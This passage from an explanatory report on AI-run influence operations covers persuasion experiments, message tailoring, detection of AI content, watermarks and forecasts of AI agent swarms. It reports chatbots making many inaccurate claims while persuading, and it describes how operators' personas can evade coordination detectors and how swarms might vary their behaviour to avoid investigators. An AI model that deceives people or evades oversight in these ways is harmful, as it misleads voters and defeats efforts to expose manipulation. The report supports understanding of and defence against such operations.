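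A persona that is supposed to be a mother in Texas would seem fake if she answered every message instantly with 300 words, so an operator who wants to pass for human will probably have to accept something like the slower AI's performance. People rated the slower version as more human, and it was still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary Prolific user. The operator could also run thousands of copies of it, which isn't possible with champion debaters. Operators whose chatbot is openly an AI don't have to limit its speed or length.

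The fourth experiment tested whether AI's advantage in changing opinions extended to raising money. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same, and was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the canvassers gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Canvassers normally work face to face, where their voice and manner may help them, so the test shows only that AI was more persuasive in text. However, much online influence takes place in text.

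### Why more claims persuade more people

Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the number of checkable claims it can fit into a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

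The slowed-down AI provides better evidence, because the researchers deliberately changed its speed and length. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were, and of how much they had learned, each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by only 7. Among the human persuaders, too, groups that made more claims were more persuasive. The experiment does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, since the slower AI also wrote less of everything. Hackenburg and colleagues also don't know why making more claims would help. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

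Lin and colleagues similarly found that their chatbots were far less persuasive when barred from using facts. Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. They tested the instruction to use facts in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total, and found no overall benefit. In the second experiment, from November 2025, the instruction cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but those gains were well within the margin of error. The drop for GPT-5 is better supported, because the instruction also made an older GPT model less persuasive.

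Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Heavy use of named sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how much the conversations persuaded people. Urging people to do something specific, such as signing a petition, had the strongest relationship with persuasion. This may be partly because a chatbot suggests a petition once someone already seems to agree, and the researchers warn against treating the relationship as cause and effect.

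The two sets of results may be compatible, because Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, whereas Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the sources and figures were, and a message can contain many claims with few citations. A newer model may also make plenty of claims without being told to, so the instruction might mostly make its messages duller. Instructions that worked on one model may therefore fail on the next, and an operator would have to test them on real people to find out.

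### The cost in accuracy

A model that makes more claims also tends to make a larger share of false ones. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on facts. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. Rand's explanation in Science News is that a model made to produce enough facts will "run out of good ones".

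Under the most persuasive settings, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or roughly seven, were inaccurate. The average across all settings was about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

The false claims don't seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, too, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. An operator therefore has little to gain from adding lies to a message that already contains plenty of true or half-true claims. Adding them also carries little risk, because the audience mostly can't tell. In the 2026 experiments, people who had heard a larger share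 of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though, as Vargiu and Nai note, all of them had instructions to stay factual. The trade-off varies by model. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, which suggests that developers can reduce the trade-off.

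### How long the shift lasts

Most of the shift fades. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 and the same choice, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

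A remaining shift of 1.9 points is surprisingly large for one 14-minute conversation most of a year earlier, though it won't decide much on its own. The estimates of the cost per persuaded voter assumed an effect that was still present after about a month, so an operator who needed it to last until the following year would pay considerably more. If the operator timed the conversations for the last days of a campaign, less of the effect would fade before the vote. We don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the shift, which matters because a persona that befriends people can talk to them every week.

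### What the experiments leave out

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Those in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Most people in the British experiments kept talking for longer than they had to, which suggests they didn't find the conversations very tedious. But fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar to talk to a chatbot did so. If those few had each moved by 13 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would have been about a tenth of a point.

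Participants in these conversations also heard from one side at a time. Vargiu and Nai point out that in a real campaign, many messages compete for attention and people can ignore any of them. An opponent can also use the same models. Two equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel each other out, or the first to reach a voter might keep an advantage. Researchers can't tell which would happen from conversations with a single persuader.

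Most of the results are people's own ratings of their attitudes, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, although that makes it hard to explain the shifts that lasted for months. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It also found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A large attitude shift is therefore a poor guide to whether people will act. Signing a petition or giving up part of a £1 bonus also takes less thought than voting.

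The newest models compared with human experts were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well be more persuasive, but general ability doesn't reliably predict persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet both were less persuasive than its March 2025 version.

The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts. This limit should protect people somewhat, since most get at least some of their political views from friends and family. It protects them much less when an operator impersonates someone they trust, as operators did by cloning an Iranian activist's Telegram account.

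## Does tailoring a message to its target make it more persuasive?

Tailoring means fitting a message to a group or person using data about them. People worried about it long before language models could write. Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm, used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election, and journalists spent years asking whether such methods could swing votes. Campaigns could then sort voters into groups but could not afford to write a separate message for each voter, which a language model can now do for almost nothing.

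"Tailoring" can mean several things. One is adapting content to groups, as LKM Company, the French agency behind a network of fake news sites, did when it gave the same story a different slant for each group. Another is giving a model one person's age, party or personality and having it choose arguments for that person. A chatbot can also tailor its replies by answering whatever objections a person raises, which requires no data collected in advance.

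*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 discussed people's own conspiracy beliefs with them and reduced those beliefs by about 21 per cent, with effects that lasted at least two months. The experiment doesn't show whether tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) points out that the model tailored every persuasive conversation, so there was no untailored version to compare.

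Personal data can help only if people respond differently to the same arguments. Suppose an operator has one argument about cost and another about fairness. The cost argument moves half the audience 8 points and the fairness argument moves them 4, while the other half responds the opposite way. Sending everyone the same argument moves them 6 points on average, and perfect matching moves them 8. If the data lets the operator guess correctly three times out of four, the average is 7. But if each person moves 6.5 points for the argument that works better on them and 5.5 for the other, even perfect matching gains only half a point over sending everyone the same argument.

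### Evidence that personal data helps

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants debate either another person or GPT-4 in writing for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

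GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents without it. Participants who faced GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent's side. When GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64 per cent of the time.

That comparison replaces the human with an AI and also gives the AI data, so isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but that result came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, Salvi and colleagues report that the odds were 49 per cent higher with the data, with a 95 per cent interval from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher. The data may have helped a great deal or not at all, and they now say that the comparison cannot show which. Human debaters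 who had the same information did no better than those who didn't.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tailored messages to personality instead of demographics. For example, they asked GPT-3 for one iPhone advertisement aimed at "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. More extraverted people tended to prefer the extraverted advertisement. Matching advertisements to openness to experience also worked, but matching them to agreeableness did not. Telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities made no detectable difference.

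Some of the effects extended to how much people said they would pay. Participants one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more, on a scale up to $1,000, for the iPhone in the extraverted advertisement. These participants had seen several advertisements, but in a stricter experiment, 320 participants each saw only one iPhone advertisement and one political speech about climate change. They still rated matching messages as more persuasive, but matching had no significant effect on how much they would pay or donate.

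*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports similar evidence from real political advertising. It scored ten advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK on how well each would appeal to people high in openness. In two experiments, with 440 and 804 participants, people found an advertisement more persuasive when its score was close to their own openness score.

### Evidence that it adds little

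*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment with 8,587 Americans in July 2023. GPT-4 wrote 200-word political arguments for individual participants while they took a survey. Some participants read an argument written without any information about them. Others read one based on between one and nine correct facts about them, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. A smaller group read arguments based on incorrect facts, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how many points each type of message shifted participants' views, compared with the control group.

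| Issue | No personal data | Correct data | Incorrect data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, although the difference could easily be due to chance. On China and NATO, they did significantly worse. Each extra fact used to tailor a message added an estimated 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

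Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument on an issue may work best for nearly everybody. GPT-4's messages may also have relied on wrong assumptions about what particular groups believe, or on stereotypes, as if all Democrats held the same view. Participants who read tailored messages were 3 percentage points more likely to suspect that an AI had written them.

In the largest test of tailoring with personal data, the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several methods. In the simplest, they gave the model each person's starting view on the issue and written explanation of it. In others, they trained models on conversations that included this information along with details such as age, education and party, or used a reward model to choose each reply based on all of this information.

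Across all these methods, personal data added an average of 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a shift of 8.5 points. No method added more than a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personal data did on average.

Even without the data, these models could learn a good deal about a person from what the person typed in conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only what having information in advance added. However, Argyle and colleagues also found that single tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones in two American experiments, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. Their experiments could reliably detect a difference of two points or more, but not one of half a point.

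Lin and colleagues' work on voters shows how easily the effect of tailoring can be overestimated. According to Yazan and colleagues, tailoring looked like the most effective strategy when Lin's team analysed three experiments in which the chatbots were given participants' political preferences. When Lin's team ran a fourth experiment with an untailored group, they found no significant difference between the tailored and untailored conditions.

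### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare tailored messages with different alternatives. In most of Matz and colleagues' experiments, the alternative was a message written for the opposite sort of person, or for people with other moral values. A mismatched message can be less persuasive than a generic one, so beating it is not strong evidence for tailoring. In the NATO row of the table, messages based on correct data beat those based on incorrect data by almost five points, but the generic message beat both. Only the last of Matz and colleagues' experiments compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. They count it as further support for tailoring, but it tested advertisements for consumer products, namely trainers and weekends in Rome.

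Many of the positive results are also ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, which may not match how much it influenced anyone. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charity appeals in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their decisions to donate.

The kind of data used for tailoring may also matter. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to demographics shouldn't be expected to work on people who care little about their own demographics, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) calls this a possible but premature explanation for the mixed results, because the studies differ in so many other ways. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result does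 not rule out that better tailoring could work. The 2025 British experiments used a wider range of information, but no personality tests.

Message length could be another reason. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so the choice of arguments mattered. When a chatbot makes 20 claims in a conversation, information about the person is less useful, because the chatbot will probably make the claim that appeals to them anyway. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

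The British estimate deserves the most weight for political conversations. It comes from a study that compared tailored with untailored chatbots, measured changes in attitude, and had a sample large enough to detect a small effect. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and data, and their wide interval includes both small and large benefits.

### Richer data and memory

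An operator's persona could talk to someone for weeks and remember everything they said. In the closest experiment so far, Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another had a profile based on a long survey of the person's personality, life events and hobbies, and a third had no information from outside the current conversation.

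People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Over the five days, all three groups grew closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent. After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less willing to follow its advice than those in the third group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too early may come across as presumptuous. But the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on during the first day, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference.

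Memory may have had some effects that would interest an operator. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the version that remembered them. In a separate task at the end, they also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. These findings come from exploratory analyses and need replication. The experiment also measured openness to personal advice and did not try to change participants' politics. Its most relevant result for a persona that befriends people is probably that five days of contact built closeness even without stored data.

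Using personal details clumsily can make a message less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people in the UK about an invented flood barrier and an expert recommendation to set aside money for its risks. A chatbot then argued against the experts. For some participants, it explained its arguments through their job, studies or hobbies, and openly said it was doing so. In a neutral tone, this version lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than a plain version without the personal details. When the chatbot also used praise and emojis, it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

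Yazan and colleagues found that references to people's backgrounds had no detectable effect on their decisions. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot. The references made the chatbot's answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about flooding, which may have weakened the arguments. An operator would presumably hide the tailoring and choose different arguments for different people, but the study tested neither tactic.

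### What operators attempt

Influence operators and their contractors evidently think personal data is worth having. In a New York Times article in August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. They wrote that GoLaxy's system gathers social media data, profiles individuals and runs personas that adapt to their targets. The documents link the company to work in Hong Kong around the 2020 national security law and in Taiwan before the 2024 election. They also refer to profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied doing such work. The documents are evidence of what the company wanted to build, but no published study has measured whether its personas changed anyone's mind in Hong Kong or Taiwan.

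An Istanbul company built a platform for Malaysian elections and advertised it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". According to Anthropic, the company used the platform's voter and census data to target disputes over race, religion and royalty in each constituency. These messages were tailored to places and groups, so the experiments on individual data don't directly test this approach.

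The platform's dashboards counted only likes and views from its own fake accounts. A user could set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one requested a million for the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no evidence that the content spread to real communities and placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale.

The operation that Anthropic links to the MEK, the exiled Iranian opposition group, profiled individuals in much more detail. Its operators collected data from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They also used about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people. Anthropic does not report whether the profiles made the operators' messages more convincing. It put this operation in Category Two as well.

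An operator can also use personal data to choose whom to approach, which may help more than tailoring the wording. A Chinese operation that tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria used Claude to search group chats for people who were under financial stress, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. Experiments that assign messages to people at random can't measure the benefit of selecting targets this way.

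An operator who wants to know whether tailoring works must test it on real people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites a study in which tests on simulated users suggested that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour. When the researchers tried the chatbots on humans, the personalised ones had no significant advantage.

### No shared text to answer

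Tailoring can make an operation harder to counter even if it makes the messages almost no more persuasive. Investigators look for the same wording on different accounts, journalists quote what an operation has published, and opponents reply to it. All of them need messages that more than one person can see. If 10,000 people each get a different message in private, nobody outside can compare the messages, and a recipient cannot know that thousands of others have heard from the same operator. A public correction of one version may be irrelevant to people who received another.

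Recipients may not notice that a message was written for them. Hackenburg and Margetts instructed GPT-4 not to reveal that it had personal information. Participants who read tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than those who read generic messages to say that the message would appeal to people somewhat similar to themselves.

Private messages also let an operator tell different people incompatible things. LKM Company's opposing versions of a story were on public websites, where anyone who found both could compare them. In September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. Anthropic treated this as a sign of coordination. An operator who adapts content only to groups still leaves a text for each group, while one-to-one conversations leave nothing similar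 in public.

Door-to-door canvassing has always had this problem, but it needs canvassers, and any of them can show a reporter the script. Former employees of the Internet Research Agency told reporters about their daily instructions. An operator who replaces the staff with a model has fewer people who could expose the operation.

Even without personal data, a chatbot leaves investigators without a common text, because a language model rarely words two conversations identically. But the arguments may vary much less than the wording. When Argyle and colleagues had an AI model summarise the main argument of each persuasive text in one sentence, the summaries for tailored and generic messages overlapped heavily. The researchers wanted the arguments to be comparable, so an operator who tried could probably produce more variety.

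If the arguments do overlap, opponents could counter thousands of private messages by answering a few common arguments. They would first need a sample of the messages, and recipients could supply some if they realised there was something to report. The company that runs the model can see far more of them, unless the sender uses an open-weight model.

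## Why can AI-run operations be harder to detect?

An investigator with a set of suspicious posts can ask whether a machine wrote them and, separately, whether the accounts that posted them are secretly working together. The Internet Research Agency's staff coordinated their posts closely but wrote them by hand, and a shopkeeper who has a chatbot write her advertisements isn't coordinating with anyone. Language models have made both questions harder to answer, although the newest models are also good at recognising text that other models wrote.

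### How well people recognise AI content

People are mostly bad at recognising AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 that asked people to tell AI content from human work. Only two of the 24 results on text were clearly better than guessing, compared with three of seven on images and all three on voices. A dozen of the studies had 21 judges or fewer, so even a fairly good score could be luck. But people did just as badly in some larger studies. In one, 565 people in the United States judged whether social media accounts belonged to bots or humans, and did about as well as chance.

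One of the two successes with text came from people who had been told in advance that their chat partner might be an AI. They were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people who hadn't been told. The study had only 21 participants, so these figures are rough, but most people on social media are in the position of those who hadn't been told. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another experiment, in which people mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77 per cent of the time after talking to it for five minutes.

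Voices are a little easier to detect. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people classified both voices and faces better than chance, but that may not be good enough to protect anyone. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners recognised AI voices as artificial about 60 per cent of the time and mistook a clone for the person it imitated about 80 per cent of the time.

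Video used to be the hardest medium to fake, and people may still expect it to be. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 five-second clips of a person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Viewers, who watched without sound, recognised 52.6 per cent of the fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent in two older collections of deepfakes. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people watched a mixture of real and generated footage. They spotted 79 per cent of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture but only 43 per cent of those made from a written description.

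Viewers in that experiment also mistook 36 per cent of the real footage for AI-generated. Such mistakes can help an operator too, because a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake.

### How well software recognises it

Software is much better than people at recognising long AI-written texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked general-purpose AI models who had written each of more than 36,000 essays, stories, news articles and other documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI, the same share as Pangram, a commercial detector. Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English documents written by humans, and Pangram flagged none.

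This ability is new. On a smaller sample of the same documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who had written the prose 55 per cent of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, did so 94 per cent of the time. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the finding that cheaper general-purpose models can match its product does not serve the company's interests.

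The documents averaged 751 words, so the result applies better to fake news sites than to social media posts. Texts that mix human and AI work are also harder to detect. When a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 detected the AI's part 81 per cent of the time. But the AI had barely changed some of these texts, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call them AI-written.

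Short posts are harder to identify as AI-generated because they give a detector less text to analyse. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that the best detector's score improved by about 7.5 per cent as posts grew from 50 characters to more than 150. Posts by larger models were also harder to detect, as were replies by a model that had been given the conversation it was replying to.

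A detector's training matters even more than the length of the post. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested several detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human tweets. A detector trained for the task caught between 69 and 99 per cent of the tweets by a small open-weight model, depending on how the model was prompted. Binoculars, a general-purpose detector, caught less than 5 per cent of the same tweets. The hardest tweets to catch came from a version of GPT-4o that had received further training. A platform that doesn't know which model an operator is using can't train its detector on that model, although the newest general-purpose models may need less of this training to work as detectors.

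Video detectors become outdated quickly. Shykula's team tested nine of them on new, fully synthetic clips. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 94 per cent on a collection of face-swap and talking-face videos but 50 per cent on the new clips, where the best of the nine scored 70 per cent. All nine were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so the test is weak evidence about detectors that their developers keep up to date.

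Commercial detectors do better, but they have also struggled outside the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy and freely available detectors scored about half as high as usual. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult still images and found that commercial services typically did best. Of those images, 79 were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have been 79 per cent accurate.

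### Why a small error rate produces many false accusations

On social media the proportions are reversed, because most posts don't belong to an influence operation. Suppose that 2 per cent of a million posts do, which is 20,000 posts. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 18,000 posts correctly and 9,800 wrongly. Slightly more than a third of the flagged posts don't belong to an operation, even though the detector classifies almost 99 per cent of all posts correctly. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

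| Of a million posts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged posts that belong to the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% come from an operation; the detector catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| The same detector, but only 0.2% come from an operation | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
| 2% come from an operation; a tenth of the ordinary posts have been through paraphrasing software, and the detector wrongly flags 14% of those | 18,000 | 22,540 | 44% |
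| 2% come from an operation; the detector recognises AI text perfectly, and AI wrote every post in the operation and a tenth of the ordinary ones | 20,000 | 98,000 | 17% |

The 14 per cent in the third row was measured in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which tested nine detectors that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human texts. After software paraphrased those human texts, Binoculars flagged 14 per cent of them, and two versions of another detector flagged 15 and 20 per cent. The other six flagged 7 per cent or less, so the problem depends a great deal on the detector.

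A platform can also choose how cautious to be. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT existed, so any flag was almost certainly a mistake. Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, made very few mistakes. But GPTZero's mistakes rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted essays it had labelled as mixed or judged with low confidence. A platform that wants to catch operators who edit their AI drafts will have to count such uncertain cases, and will therefore accuse more innocent people.

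Better detectors would solve the problem in the first three rows, and for long English texts they may largely have done so already. They can't solve the problem in the fourth row, because many people use AI to translate, correct or write their posts without deceiving anyone about who they are or what they want. The assumption that these people account for a tenth of ordinary posts is only an illustration, but as such use becomes more common, a detector's result becomes weaker evidence of deceit.

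Operations also publish a lot of material that no AI wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute in Israel whose promoters very probably worked from Russia. Of the 36 articles on its website that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of other people's work, some of them credited to the wrong academics. An AI detector would presumably have classified most of them as human-written.

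### Watermarks and provenance records

Developers can mark content when they create it, so that others don't have to guess its origin later. One kind of mark is a watermark, a hidden signal that an AI system puts into its output, as Google's SynthID does. Another is a provenance record, which shows where a file came from and how it has changed, and has a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. The main standard for these records, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, also covers real photographs, so a camera can sign a picture as it takes it.

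A valid watermark or provenance record is much stronger evidence than a detector's estimate, but investigators can infer very little from its absence. A screenshot usually lacks the original's provenance record, and a platform may discard the record when it compresses an upload. Image watermarks can withstand more alteration, though heavy editing may damage them. A text watermark is typically a slight statistical preference for some words over others, which rewriting or translation weakens.

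Deshmukh and colleagues add that marking depends on developers choosing to take part and does nothing about unmarked material already in circulation. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) considers watermarks unsuitable for catching adversaries because someone has to build the mark into the generator. An operator who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Marks may therefore be more useful for proving that something is genuine. For example, a broadcaster can sign its own footage so that viewers can check a suspicious copy against it.

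Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate so that software can recognise the content as AI-generated, with an exception for tools that only help with ordinary editing. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it was made with AI. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

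The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty, so the deadline for older systems depends on the final amendment. Most of the burden falls on AI companies, which is sensible because operators who already hide behind fake identities are unlikely to label their deepfakes. The law could still expose operators who use a mainstream product and don't remove its marks.

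### Coordination without copies

Language models can give each persona its own wording and interests at almost no cost. This makes the traditional search for accounts that post the same text or links, or post at the same time, less effective.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then added groups of 5 to 20 fake channels run by a language model. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and mostly posted ordinary comments on the day's news, but also promoted its group's invented story. Because the researchers made the fake channels, they knew exactly which ones a detector should find. Investigators of real operations almost never know this.

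A search for identical text found every channel in the groups that copied and pasted a story, but did no better than guessing when each channel reworded it. Searches for shared links and for simultaneous posting also each worked only on groups with that pattern.

Comparing messages by meaning worked much better. The researchers used software that turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. It found every group that promoted its story often, including groups that wrote half their posts in Russian and half in English. Translation and rewording alone are therefore not enough to evade a good detector.

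Quieter groups were harder to find because real news channels covering the same events post similar things, so the invented channels no longer stood out. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the group. With the threshold set low enough to catch 80 per cent of the invented channels in the hardest case, the software also flagged 17 per cent of the real ones on average.

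These false alarms were spread unevenly across political camps. The detector wrongly flagged 30 per cent of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The channels at greatest risk were those that habitually relay the same agencies and state media, which doesn't prove they are part of a secret operation. A platform that relied on such a detector could punish some political communities far more than others.

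In one respect, the experiment probably makes detection look harder than it is for a platform, because the software saw only public messages. A platform also knows when and from where an account registered and what devices it uses. In another respect, the experiment may make detection look easier than it is, because the invented channels had only two weeks of history and real operators often use old accounts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that tests of bot detectors are often too easy because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. Comparing bots with real people who post as often would be fairer.

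Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which an AI wrote for every channel, honest or not. All their detectors failed there because the honest channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels do, so a campaign did not stand out. The simulation exaggerates this effect because a single model wrote everything. But if many honest users let a few popular models write their posts, searching for similar meanings could become less useful on real platforms too.

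### AI swarms: what is forecast and what is observed

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a swarm as a large group of AI agents, programs that can plan and act with little supervision, which share a goal while each keeps its own identity. Older bot networks repeated one script, but a swarm could talk to people, remember what they said and adjust, and one operator could run thousands of personas.

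They expect five abilities to matter most. Agents could coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders, and map a community to find where to join it. They could imitate human slang and posting habits, test variations of a message continuously, and stay in a community for as long as the operator liked. Current detection methods look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, but agents could deliberately vary their behaviour. If the agents also organised themselves, investigators would find no chain of command to trace.

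Schroeder and colleagues are most immediately worried about false consensus. People often judge what is normal or true by what others seem to think, and they give a view more weight when many apparently unconnected people express it than when one person keeps repeating it. A swarm could create the appearance of many independent people agreeing. Genuine users would also face accusations of being bots, which could drive some of them out of public discussion.

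Most of what "How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" describes was a forecast when it was published in June 2025. The paper called swarms an "imminent development" and expected humans to keep steering them in the near term. It had more limited examples of what had already been observed: deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan and India, fabricated news outlets, and laboratory experiments on persuasion. The paper also predicted that swarms will improve themselves, but said they need measurable feedback to do so. Likes and replies are easy to count, but they don't show whether anyone has changed their mind, so a swarm that optimises for them may become popular without becoming persuasive.

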